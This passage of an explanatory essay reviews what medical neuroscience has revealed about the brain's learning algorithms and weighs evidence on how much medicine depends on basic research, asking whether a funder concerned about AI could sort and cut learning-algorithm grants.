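Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and then one drop of juice arrives. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so before the light it always expects nothing. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose for simplicity that the monkey corrects each expectation by the whole error at once. On the first trial, nothing is surprising until the juice arrives, when the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The tone now has a value of 1. On the second trial, the tone itself is good news, with an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and that becomes the value of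 the light. The errors on the first three trials are:

| Trial | Light comes on | Tone sounds | Juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The error has moved from the juice to the earliest sign of it. The response of the dopamine neurons moves in the same way, though real monkeys need many more trials. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the drop in the neurons' activity. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a task with several steps, the responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed the size of the predicted error at each step.

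This was a much more detailed leak than H.M.'s case because it included an equation, but engineers already had that equation. Richard Sutton had published the general method in 1988, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces its roots to psychologists' experiments on animal learning. The recordings encouraged AI researchers by suggesting that the brain used a method like theirs, but they didn't provide a new one. They also left out the hardest part of credit assignment, because dopamine is a broadcast signal and doesn't indicate whether an individual synapse helped.

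Schultz's laboratory in Switzerland had grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation, and Parkinson's disease was the original medical reason for the recordings. Montague (1996) and his co-authors had set out the theory a year earlier with money from different funders: the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a British research council and Baylor College of Medicine.

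A funder who spared only disease research would have paid for the first experiment, with the box of food. The experiments with cues and juice were plainly studies of the learning algorithm, but a disease funder would still have had legitimate reasons to support them. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes how drugs that raise dopamine activity help people with Parkinson's disease move but can interfere with some kinds of learning. Addictive drugs also act on the dopamine system. Doctors trying to understand either problem would have needed to know what dopamine neurons signal, so somebody would probably have found the prediction error even under a strict cut, perhaps some years later.

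### An idea that went from AI to the brain

In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard University reported a refinement of the dopamine theory, this time based on an idea from AI. DeepMind had already found that programs played Atari games better when they learned the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. The researchers then looked for signs of the same approach in recordings from mouse dopamine neurons.

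The method needs only a small change to the learning rule. Each unit has two learning rates, one for pleasant surprises and one for disappointments:

V ← V + α⁺δ if δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ is negative

If an animal gets either one drop of juice or nine, with equal chances, a unit with equal rates settles at a prediction of about 5, the average. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, the prediction settles at about 7, where the upward correction after nine drops (3 × 2) balances the downward correction after one drop (1 × 6). With the rates reversed, it settles at about 3. Six drops would then produce a positive error in the unit that predicts 3 and a negative error in the unit that predicts 7. Together, such units hold information about how much the reward varies.

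The dopamine neurons differed in roughly this way. They switched from negative to positive responses at different sizes of reward, and those with higher switching points gave more weight to good surprises, according to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*. The researchers could use the responses to work out the range of rewards the mice had received, but the recordings didn't show how the differences between neurons arise. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported a similar pattern in the cortex of monkeys.

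DeepMind paid its own researchers, who were mainly interested in learning rather than disease. A public funder could have declined to fund the mouse recordings, but by 2020 AI developers already had the algorithm that those recordings supported.

### Single neurons in epilepsy patients

When drugs don't control someone's epilepsy, surgeons may insert thin electrodes deep into the brain to find where the seizures start. The patient then waits in hospital, often for a week or two, until enough seizures have occurred. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use this time to record the spikes of individual neurons, through fine wires at the ends of the electrodes, while the patient looks at pictures or tries to remember something.

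Some of these neurons, called concept cells, respond to one person or place in very different pictures, and even to the written name. In 2015 Matias Ison, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried reported recording such cells during learning in 14 patients, who saw pictures of a familiar person in front of a famous landmark. Some neurons that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark as well, often after the patient had seen the pair just once.

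Researchers have since studied concept cells during sleep. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes recordings from 17 patients. In the morning, the researchers showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures to find some that activated particular neurons. They made a simple story from up to 12 of those pictures, and the patient learned it in the evening. During the night, the neurons' activity reflected what was in the story but not the order of events. In rats, by contrast, place cells tend to repeat the order of a journey. This difference might help an engineer decide what a program should replay, though the human result comes from one kind of story and one small group of patients.

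Hospitals and insurers pay for the surgery because the patient needs it, and research grants pay for the extra recordings. The NIH's neurology institute has supported Fried's recordings at the University of California, Los Angeles, for many years. Fried also took part in the study that timed electrical pulses to patients' slow waves during sleep. A funder could refuse grants for memory tests in these patients without stopping their treatment. But the electrodes would still be there, and another funder would need to pay only for the research.

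In human patients, doctors place electrodes where they expect to find seizures, and the electrodes detect spikes but not the synapses that caused them. When a patient's neuron begins to respond to the Eiffel Tower, researchers can't tell which of its inputs became stronger or whether a plateau potential came first, though they could in a mouse.

### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

Epilepsy surgery also provided the tissue for the most detailed large map of human cortex. Surgeons treating a 45-year-old woman had to remove a piece of her temporal cortex to reach a diseased part of the hippocampus underneath. Researchers at Harvard and Google cut the piece into more than 5,000 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, and photographed them with an electron microscope. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues,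 2024) presents the resulting map, known as H01, which covers about one cubic millimetre and contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

Its most interesting finding for the study of learning is that a few connections between neurons are unusually strong. When one neuron connects to another, it usually makes a single synapse, as it did in 96.5% of the connections in H01. Fewer than one in a thousand had four or more, yet one neuron made 53 synapses onto a single neighbour. When the researchers simulated neurons forming synapses at random with whatever cells were in reach, they got far fewer strong connections than they had found in H01.

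Some of the strong connections may be memories, but the map shows only one moment, so it can't show whether experience created them, or by what rule. The woman's epilepsy or her medicines might also have altered the tissue, although it looked normal under an ordinary microscope. Shapson-Coe and colleagues hope that comparing many maps will eventually reveal how the brain stores what it has learned, but they say methods for interpreting such maps are at a very early stage. They also note that even worms with identical genes differ in about 40% of the connections between their neurons. H01 therefore fits Byrnes's view that wiring maps reveal little about learning rules, though one map can't prove it.

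The tissue came from medical treatment, but the map's funders had different aims. NIMH and the Stanley Center, a psychiatric research centre in Massachusetts, supported it. So did the NIH's BRAIN Initiative and the US National Science Foundation, which support research on the normal brain, and IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA had also helped fund the big map of mouse visual cortex, under a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, which aimed to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the cortex. A rule that spared "research using tissue from patients" would therefore have spared a project partly funded by an agency that openly wanted better AI.

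### Learning to type without moving

Research on brain-computer interfaces is a newer way for medical work to reveal information about the brain's learning algorithms. In the BrainGate trials, surgeons implant small arrays of electrodes in the cortex of people with paralysis, and a computer translates their neural activity into words or cursor movements. One participant, T18, has a spinal cord injury in his neck and can't move his fingers, but he types by trying to move them. The system distinguishes 30 attempted movements, enough for a whole keyboard, and a language model helps correct errors.

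*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes how participant T18 went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 with practice. Some of the gain could have come from the computer, which engineers recalibrated every day with a growing amount of data. But the decoder's design and accuracy stayed the same, so much of the gain probably came from T18. As he improved, the electrodes let researchers follow activity in his premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Few human experiments track learning for so long in this much detail.

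The funders of BrainGate, including the NIH and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, pay for it because it could restore speech and movement. The official purpose of the BrainGate2 trial is to find out whether the electrodes are safe. Yet *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a paper about a man with the paralysing disease ALS, reports discoveries made with data from the trial rather than the trial's main results. Forbidding such use of the data would be strange. A patient who has accepted brain surgery would probably like researchers to learn as much as they can from it, and knowing more about how people learn to use the device could help improve it.

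Researchers also can't tell from T18's recordings which synapses changed. Francioni and Harnett saw teaching signals in mice by imaging dendrites under a microscope, but researchers have no comparable way to watch a human volunteer's dendrites.

### Who would find the rule for changing synapses?

These cases give a reason to doubt that disease research would uncover everything anyway, because none of this work found the rule by which a synapse changes. Studies of H.M. showed where the brain forms new memories. Schultz's experiments on monkeys showed what a group of neurons signals, and recordings from patients with electrodes have shown what single neurons respond to before and after learning.

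Knowledge of the brain's learning rules has come mostly from animal experiments designed to find them, including those behind long-term potentiation, behavioural time-scale plasticity and the two rules that Wright and colleagues found in a single neuron. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* notes that ethical rules usually limit direct recordings from single neurons to animals. Some patients with epilepsy are an exception, but no doctor would damage a healthy part of a patient's brain to test a theory of plasticity.

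Tissue removed in surgery is a partial exception. Neurons in a fresh slice can stay alive for hours, so researchers can stimulate them and measure how their synapses change. In 2010 a Dutch team did this with hippocampal tissue from epilepsy patients. Synapses got stronger even when the receiving neuron fired up to 80 milliseconds before the sending one, an order that typically weakens synapses in rodents. The experiment measured a detail of the learning rule in human tissue. But a slice isn't learning anything, and the team knew what to look for because others had already studied timing in animals.

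Disease research on animals is a much bigger source of leakage. A scientist who wants to know why synapses fail in mice with a disease also has to measure how they work in healthy mice. The fragile X researchers found unusually strong long-term depression by making this comparison. A laboratory studying Alzheimer's disease could do almost everything that Wright and colleagues did, with the same microscope, and have a good medical reason for each step. The healthy animals would serve as controls, but an AI developer could use their results and ignore the rest.

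So the amount of leakage depends heavily on what the funder spares. If it exempted only research on patients and their tissue, researchers would keep publishing findings about the regions involved in learning and the signals in them, but progress on the rule for changing synapses would probably slow a lot. If it also exempted animal studies of disease, as it would have to do to keep funding the stroke project described in the first section, much of the knowledge about the rule could leak as well, though more slowly and with less attention to the questions that interest engineers.

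Leakage is also a particular problem for the cut that seemed least harmful to medicine, the one to studies of how healthy animals choose which experiences to replay. Researchers can study the same question in epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in the hippocampus and sleep in hospital every night.

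## How much does medicine depend on basic research, by measurement?

The stroke device and the failed fragile X drugs suggest opposite answers, and a few cases can't show which is more typical. Several researchers have tried counting instead. Some start with a treatment and trace the papers behind it, while others start with a large set of grants and look for later patents that cite the results. Almost all of these counts cover all of medicine, so they have to be applied to brain research with care.

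### Which papers led to open-heart surgery?

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known count in *Science* in 1976, where they tried to measure where medical advances had come from. They were responding to a 1966 study of weapons by the US Department of Defense, which concluded that university research had contributed very little to new weapons and that research with a definite mission had worked best. Comroe and Dripps thought it would be a mistake to apply this lesson to medicine.

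Grant, Green and Mason (2003) describe the method in *From Bedside to Bench*. Comroe and Dripps asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine. With the help of consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had required. Open-heart surgery, for example, needed blood typing, anticoagulants and a heart-lung machine. They then picked out 529 key papers.

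Comroe and Dripps found that 41% of the key papers had no clinical aim. They counted a paper as clinical if it showed any interest in a disease, even in a brief mention, unless that was only speculation at the end. People also quote their finding that 62% of the key papers were basic research, but that figure includes any research that tried to explain the mechanism behind an effect. The stroke project in the funder's pile would be basic by that definition, so 41% is the more useful number for a funder who plans to spare work on disease.

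In *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, Smith (1987) called the study unscientific because Comroe and Dripps hadn't explained how they chose the doctors, how many replied or how they counted the votes.

Grant and his colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies, but gave up because they couldn't find a consistent way to decide which knowledge was essential. For example, doctors had known for some time that giving a mother steroids before a premature birth helps the baby's lungs mature, but hospitals adopted the treatment widely only after a statistical analysis combined the earlier trials. If the statistical method counts as essential, it's hard to say where the list should end.

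They switched to citations, starting with recent papers on five advances in newborn care. They collected every paper these cited, kept the 5% with the most citations, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. After a lag of about 17 years, between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, far below 62%.

This result has problems too. The researchers classified each paper by its journal, and about 40% of the papers were labelled "unknown", according to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010). The organisation defends animal research, so it is not neutral, but it quotes an email in which Grant himself calls the classification "too crude".

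Even a perfect version of either study wouldn't show whether research with no clinical aim was more productive than average, which a funder needs to know. Suppose 41% of the papers behind medical advances really had no clinical aim. Such research was less productive than average if it made up 60% of all research at the time, but much more productive if it made up only 20%. Comroe and Dripps couldn't tell which was true because they looked only at research that had succeeded.

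### Do grants that name a disease lead to more patents?

A later study, *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017), avoided this problem by starting with the grants. It followed 365,380 NIH grants, almost all of those awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent that acknowledged the grant, while 31% produced at least one paper that a private-sector patent later cited, and 5% produced a paper cited in a patent on a marketed drug.

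The researchers used software to match each grant's abstract to a standard index of medical terms. They called a grant disease-oriented if its abstract matched at least one disease, and about half of the grants met this criterion. Private patents cited work from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others.

That difference is small for a funder who hopes to protect medicine by sparing grants that name a disease. If the NIH had refused 1,000 grants that named no disease, it would have lost about 300 whose results later appeared in patents, compared with about 350 if it had refused 1,000 that named a disease.

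When the researchers counted only patents on marketed drugs, the two groups did about equally well in the end, although grants without a disease focus took longer. Grants for work on simple organisms were almost as likely to lead to patents as those for work on more complex ones. But Li and colleagues also found little support for the claim that basic research is much more productive than applied research.

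The true difference between the two groups could be larger than five percentage points. Scientists have a reason to mention a disease when they apply to a medical funder. The lever-pressing study by Wright and colleagues, for example, was presented with hopes about Alzheimer's disease and autism, although it tested how healthy mice learn. If many abstracts in the disease-oriented group described basic research like this, the measured difference would be smaller than the true one.

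A citation is also weak evidence that an inventor needed the research. Applicants cite papers partly to satisfy patent law and may cite more than they used. But the count excludes research that influenced a patent only through a later paper.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of funding. Quirks in the NIH's rules sometimes gave one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. By comparing such areas, they estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. This is better evidence that grants make a difference, but it covers only patents, many of which never help a patient.

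### Every new drug, or one in ten?

Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018), in *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*, studied 210 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2016. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for the names of each drug and its target, the molecule the drug acts on. Then they looked up which of those papers had NIH funding.

The searches found more than two million papers, 29% of which had NIH support. All 210 drugs had some associated NIH-funded research. The grants cost about $115 billion, of which about $103 billion went to research on the drugs' targets rather than the drugs themselves. The researchers regard most of the target research as basic.

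Esketamine shows why "associated with" is a loose test. A search for its target, the NMDA receptor, would bring up decades of papers on long-term potentiation, including some that a cut to learning-algorithm research would have prevented. The method would count all of them as contributing to the drug, although the drug probably didn't depend on them.

The method can also miss research that mattered. Cleary and colleagues point out that their searches may overlook papers published before anyone saw the connection to a drug or its target, and that the searches leave out laboratory methods with many uses.

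Later studies extended the count to the end of 2019. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* found NIH-funded research associated with 354 of 356 drugs. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* included more products and found NIH-funded research associated with 386 of 387, and about 90% of the years of funding went to basic research on drug targets.

The share is lower under a stricter test. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* looked for patents that came out of NIH-funded projects and help to protect a drug from competitors. It found them for only 34 drugs from the same decade, or 10.9% of those with entries in the patent databases. NIH research therefore contributed to nearly every new drug but produced a key patent for only about one in ten. Neither number is the share of drugs that patients would have gone without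 if the NIH had not funded the research.

### What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?

In 2025, when the US government was proposing to cut the NIH's budget by nearly 40%, Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat tried to get a closer estimate of that share. The four economists asked which grants would have disappeared if the budget had been that much smaller from 1980 to 2007.

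They could make a good guess because the NIH has outside scientists score each application and mostly funds the best-scoring ones first. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used the scores to identify the bottom 40% of grants. They then looked for these "at-risk" grants in the research behind 557 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023.

MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 59.4% of the 557 drugs had a patent that cited NIH-funded research, and 51.4% had one that cited research from an at-risk grant. Only 40 drugs had a direct link to an NIH project that produced findings for that drug, and 14 of these links were to at-risk projects.

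The economists acknowledge that a company might have developed a drug without the research it cited. They therefore also counted the drugs for which at least a quarter of the patent citations were to at-risk research, and found 65, or 11.7%.

| Test of a link | Drugs counted | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| NIH-funded paper on the drug or its target (Cleary and colleagues) | 210, approved 2010–2016 | 100% |
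| Patent cites any NIH-funded research (MIT News) | 557, approved 2000–2023 | 59.4% |
| Patent cites research from an at-risk grant | The same 557 | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | The same 557 | 11.7% |
| Direct link to an NIH project | The same 557 | 7.1% |

The 51.4% sounds alarming, but a little arithmetic makes it less surprising. Suppose a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers, and each paper has a 40% chance of coming from an at-risk grant. The chance that at least one of them does is:

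1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

That is close to the real result, since 51.4% is about 87% of 59.4%. A drug with several citations will usually have at least one to work funded by any large group of grants, whether or not that group was especially important. The calculation also suggests that the at-risk grants were not obviously useless, because the share would have been lower if reviewers could reliably spot research that drug developers would never use.

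The imagined cut removes the applications with the worst scores, whatever their subject, but under the proposal a funder worried about AI would refuse some of the applications that reviewers liked best.

### How long do brain treatments take?

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for neuroscience grants alone. *International Technologies on Prevention and Treatment of Neurological and Psychiatric Diseases* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses patents in the right field, but focuses on who owns them and what technologies they cover. Case studies of schizophrenia research are the best substitute.

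In *Mental Health Retrosight*, Wooding, Pollitt and colleagues (2013) studied mental health research in Canada, Britain and the United States. They followed 18 prominent projects from about 20 years earlier to see what had become of them, and traced six current treatments or advances in care back to the research behind them. They found that clinical research had done more for patients over those 20 years than basic research had. In a brief on the study, RAND recommends that funders who want to help patients within 20 years focus on clinical research.

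This is the best evidence here that cutting basic brain research would do little medical harm. But 24 case studies are a small sample, and 20 years may be too short a period. Paired vagus stimulation took 23 years to go from Kilgard's experiments on rats to approval, so a 20-year study of stroke research would have ended three years before the treatment was approved.

Other studies of medicine as a whole suggest that such waits are normal. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites research by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, who looked at prominent basic papers that clearly promised a treatment or prevention. Only a quarter had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Among discoveries that did reach patients, the median time from discovery to the first highly cited study in people was 24 years.

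People often quote 17 years as the average time from research to practice. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, note that three studies reached this number by measuring different parts of the process. The choice of starting point can change the answer greatly. A table in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* includes a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram, based on Comroe and Dripps, who traced the device's history back to early discoveries about electricity.

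*High-Throughput Screening Platforms in the Discovery of Novel Drugs for Neurodegenerative Diseases* reports that drugs acting on the central nervous system had a success rate of 6.2% between 1995 and 2007, compared with 13.3% for other drugs, and took about 20% longer to develop. The review attributes this largely to poor understanding of the diseases. That is a reason to fund disease research, but not necessarily research on how a healthy cortex learns.

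If a funder cut basic brain research in 2026, most of the lost treatments would probably have arrived in the 2040s or later, so the funder would see hardly any medical harm for many years and might wrongly conclude that the cut had done none.

In *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy*, three senior psychiatrists rated how likely each of 428 NIMH-funded schizophrenia projects was to improve patients' symptoms or quality of life within 20 years. All three rated 71% of the projects "very unlikely" to do so.

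The psychiatrists knew the disease well and rated the projects without seeing each other's answers. But they all had ties to groups that campaign for patients, they never defined "very unlikely", and nobody can check their predictions yet. They might be right about almost every project and still be wrong to dismiss the whole group. The 71% came to 302 projects. If each had an independent 1% chance of helping patients, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.99³⁰², or about 95%.

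### Can a funder apply these averages to one small field?

Learning-algorithm research is a small part of what the NIH funds, and the results for a 40% cut can't simply be scaled down to fit it. Suppose, for illustration, that this research made up 1% of NIH-funded papers and that each drug that cited any NIH-funded papers cited four. If drug developers used this research as often as any other, about 4% of those drugs would cite it. That is roughly 13 of the 557, and companies might have developed many of the 13 anyway.

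Averages for medicine as a whole can't show how much it depends on research into the brain's learning algorithms. The real number could be lower than average, because most drug developers have no use for a theory of credit assignment, or higher, because drugs for memory and mood act on the same molecules involved in learning at synapses.

Drug counts are also a poor measure of what patients get from this field. Of the four treatments commonly linked to cortical plasticity, only esketamine is a drug, so a drug count would leave out the other three. Li and colleagues included patents on devices, so their main count could pick up the stroke device, but it could miss a change in the age at which surgeons operate, because that doesn't need a patent.

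Patent records are incomplete even for drugs. In 2019, the FDA's list had patent information for only 1,079 of 6,843 drug products, according to *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks*. Counting the papers cited in clinical guidelines would avoid patents, but it would favour recent work. Grant, Cottrell and colleagues (2000) report in *Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research from papers cited in clinical guidelines* that the papers cited in 15 British guidelines had a median age of eight years.

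A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. In the National Academies' *Measuring the Impacts of Federal Investments in Research* (2011), Sampat raises this problem for heart disease, where the benefits of new treatments are large and well documented. The problem must be at least as hard to solve for brain research, which has fewer successful treatments to study.

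The counts do give a funder good reason to doubt that research is irrelevant to medicine just because it looks that way. Grants that named no disease led to patents almost as often as grants that did, and grants with poor scores still contributed to the research that many drug patents cite. A funder who spared only work with an obvious medical purpose would probably lose some later treatments. Nobody has measured how many treatments would be lost by cutting research on the brain's learning algorithms.

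Researchers could start by repeating Li and colleagues' analysis for NIH neuroscience grants, comparing studies of learning with the rest. The grant abstracts and patent records already exist, but the researchers would have to decide which grants were about the brain's learning algorithms. A funder would have to make the same decision before cutting them.

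## Can a funder tell the two kinds of grant apart?

The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), the NIH's neurology institute, already sorts its grants in roughly the way the proposal would require. Its staff read every grant it funds and record how much of the work concerns the normal nervous system and how much concerns disease. Their experience shows how far such sorting can go and what happens when applicants think one kind of grant is easier to get.

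### How NINDS sorts its grants

NINDS's *Advancing Fundamental Neuroscience Research* (2023) gives the four categories and their shares of R01s, the NIH's standard research grants.

| Category | What it covers | Average share of R01s, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic/basic | Understanding the normal nervous system, in cells, animals or people | 30% |
| Basic/disease-related | Understanding a disease, or research whose main rationale is a disease | 46% |
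| Applied/translational | Developing tests and treatments, before anyone tries them in people | 16% |
| Applied/clinical | Testing them in people, up to large trials | 8% |

An application lists a few specific aims, and the staff judge the goal of each. They then divide the grant between the categories in steps of 25%. A grant with four equal aims, three about how healthy mice learn and one about mice with strokes, would count as 75% basic/basic and 25% basic/disease-related.

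The scheme would put the first section's two applications in different categories. The mouse study is basic/basic, and the study of why neurons die after a stroke is basic/disease-related.

Sorting the grants is also manageable. Koroshetz (2016), in *National Advisory Neurological Disorders and Stroke Director’s Report*, counted 4,007 applications in 2015, of which NINDS funded 819. A funder who wanted to refuse some grants because of AI risk would need to sort them before paying instead of afterwards, but could skip the thousands of applications it was going to reject anyway.

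A few grants have no aims to judge. The R35 gives a laboratory up to $750,000 a year for as long as eight years and lets the scientists change direction. On average, 52% of R35 awards were basic/basic, a higher share than for any other type of grant in the report. NINDS makes only about 14 of these awards a year, so the loophole is small, but well-established laboratories could use it.

### Did basic research shrink, or did applicants rename it?

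The share of NINDS awards that were basic/basic fell from almost 60% in 1997 to below 30% by 2011, and stayed between 25% and 30% from 2012 to 2022. In NIH's call for applications *Promoting Research in Basic Neuroscience* (2017), NINDS reported that the basic/basic share of its budget for competing grants also fell, from 52% in 1997 to 27% in 2012.

The decline happened mainly because scientists submitted fewer basic/basic applications. Reviewers' preferences don't appear to explain it, since NINDS found that these applications had a slightly better chance of success than those in any other category. Loma Linda University's *Francis Collins Emphasizes NIH Commitment to Basic Research* (2016) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Collins, then the NIH's director, and his colleagues described the same pattern. Scientists told NINDS that they held back such applications because they thought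 the NIH wasn't interested, or because they expected reviewers to favour projects about disease.

The Society for Neuroscience's *Message From the President* reports that Story Landis, then director of NINDS, found that applications for purely basic research fell while applications for disease-focused basic research rose. The society's president thought that competition for money was pushing applicants and reviewers towards claims of disease relevance. Some applicants may have kept doing the same experiments and described them differently, but the numbers would look the same if scientists had really moved into disease research.

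Figures from the National Science Foundation (NSF) suggest that some of the decline in basic neuroscience was real. The NSF doesn't ask for a health benefit, so its applicants had no reason to invent one. *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* reports that the NSF made 200 grants for neuroscience and behaviour in 1997 and 70 in 2017. However, applications to the wider NSF division rose between 2001 and 2015, so scientists apparently still wanted to do this research. Some of them may have applied to the NIH instead and linked their work to a disease.

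Michael Lauer, who used to oversee the NIH's grants to outside scientists, looked at published papers instead. Naked Capitalism's *Funding the Fundamentals of Biomedical Science* (2025) reports his finding that 60% of NIH-supported papers in 1990 were basic, meaning that they made no explicit connection to a disease, compared with 24% in 2024. Scientists have less to gain from mentioning a disease once they've spent the money, so this is some evidence that the research itself changed. But Lauer's count still depends on what authors chose to write. A better test, which nobody seems to have done, would be to hide every mention of disease in old and new applications and ask neuroscientists whether the experiments had changed.

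If the research itself changed, a mistaken belief about what the NIH wanted was enough to redirect much of a field within 15 years, and a funder's actual refusal to support something might redirect it faster. If applicants changed only how they described their work, the labels are a poor guide to the experiments.

Even NINDS gives very different figures for how much basic research it funds. In a post published by NIH (2026) in May, the institute says it has put more than half of its base budget into fundamental neuroscience for decades. But in its 2023 report, it uses "fundamental" as another name for basic/basic, a category that has received only 25% to 30% of awards in recent years. The newer figure may include basic research on disease, which would bring the share of R01s to 76%, or it may leave out some programmes. The post doesn't explain the calculation, and NIH removed its own figures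 by category from the post after a further review.

### What the NINDS categories can't show

NINDS asks whether a study is about health or disease. A funder worried about AI would need to ask whether the study's results could help someone write down a learning algorithm, and the two questions often have different answers.

Most of the subjects that count as basic/basic have little to do with AI. They include ion channels (the pores that let charged particles in and out of cells), the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, and the barrier that keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. The 2023 report recommends that NINDS map where proteins sit inside neurons and develop sensors that track fats and sugars in living brains, neither of which would be much use to an AI engineer.

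Basic/basic research also includes studies of how the brain controls sleep, feeding and drinking. Much of that control takes place in the hypothalamus, so a funder that rejected the whole category would reject some of the research Byrnes most wants it to support.

Research with a medical purpose can also include a study of learning. Grantome, a database of grants, lists a project on sleep and recovery from stroke in rats. Its first aim is to find out which stages of sleep help the rats recover, its second is to find the brain processes that promote motor learning during sleep, and its third is to test whether better use of sleep improves recovery. The researchers have recordings from both injured and uninjured rats. A funder could label the second aim as consolidation research but couldn't easily remove it, because the researchers need to know which processes matter before they can improve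 them.

### The dispute over clinical trials

The NIH had years of trouble with the label "clinical trial", which sounds much easier to apply than "learning-algorithm research". In 2014 it adopted a broader definition because it wanted scientists to register more studies in advance and publish more of the results. The definition covers any study that assigns people to an intervention and measures the effect on a health-related biomedical or behavioural outcome.

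In 2017 the NIH published examples that alarmed scientists who did basic research on people. A study that scanned healthy volunteers' brains during a memory task might now count as a clinical trial, which meant extra forms and training. Thousands of researchers signed a letter of protest, and in 2018 Congress told the NIH to delay applying the policy to basic research. The NIH then postponed enforcing the registration and reporting rules for such studies and let scientists use other databases, but it kept its definition of a clinical trial.

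The NINDS call for basic neuroscience came out during this dispute. Its definition of basic/basic research included studies of people, but it accepted no clinical trials. A study of how healthy volunteers remember things could therefore have been excluded as a clinical trial, even though it involved no patients or treatment.

A cut that exempted clinical trials would have had the opposite problem, since it would have spared some experiments on how healthy people learn. And the scientists who protested in 2017 were mostly worried about paperwork. They would have had more reason to contest the label if their funding had depended on it.

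### Five rules and eight grants

Suppose the funder gives up on existing labels and writes its own rule. It wants to refuse projects whose main result would explain how a healthy brain chooses which connections to change or which memories to keep. It could try any of these rules:

- **Stated purpose:** refuse the project if the abstract claims no medical benefit.
- **Brain region:** refuse it if the abstract says that it studies the cortex, hippocampus, striatum or cerebellum.
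- **Level of description:** refuse it if it studies circuits or networks, but spare work on single cells and molecules.
- **Method:** refuse it if the researchers record from or alter neurons in animals as they learn.
- **Expected output:** refuse it if the main result would be a rule or theory of learning.

Real grants show where the rules go wrong. Most of the examples here come from RePORTER, the NIH's public database.

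NIH's *A dendritic nexus in the circuits that coordinate learning*, a NINDS grant to Aaron Kerlin at the University of Minnesota, is the easiest to classify. Kerlin wants to know whether spikes in the apical dendrites help solve credit assignment in the premotor cortex. His team will image the dendrites during learning, then use light to suppress their activity. The abstract mentions machine learning but no disease, and a funder applying any of the five rules would refuse the grant.

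Mark Harnett's MIT laboratory, which found the teaching signals in mouse cortex, has a similar grant, NIH's *The role of top-down dendritic processing in credit assignment and cortical dynamics*. One goal is to test whether dendrites receive "vectorized" error signals, meaning a separate correction for each neuron. But the abstract briefly mentions patients whose disorders affect the same kind of processing, and it ends with a promise of "translational potential". The rule about stated purpose would spare this project because of those few words.

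Aaron Milstein at Rutgers leads the NIH project *CRCNS*, which aims to develop a new theory of learning and test it in foraging mice. The theory concerns dendritic calcium spikes, which can make a neuron selective after a single trial. His abstract reports preliminary results suggesting that artificial neural networks perform better when they include these ideas. AI developers would have more reason to read this project than any of the other seven. But the abstract doesn't name a brain region, so a reviewer who applied the region rule would let the project through.

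Wellcome funds Colin Akerman's team at Oxford to study errors that arise inside individual cortical neurons. Wellcome's *Mechanisms of error-driven learning in cortical neurons* describes this as a "radically new view of learning in cortex" and as critical for developing treatments. The rule about stated purpose would miss this grant because it mentions treatments, and the rule about level would miss it because the proposed mechanism is inside a single cell.

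The medical grants cause the opposite problem. In the NIH grant *A Neurophysiological Approach to Post-Stroke Motor Recovery*, Tanuj Gulati at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles is looking for ways to use sleep in rehabilitation. His team will use light to disrupt coordination between the cortex and cerebellum, and electrical stimulation to strengthen it. Gulati predicts that the disruption will reduce learning and the stimulation will increase it. Three of the five rules would exclude the project.

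The region rule would also exclude NIH's *Noradrenergic mechanisms of vagus nerve stimulation mediated stroke rehabilitation*, a grant to the University of Texas at Dallas, because it is about plasticity in the motor cortex. The research could help doctors improve a treatment that patients already use.

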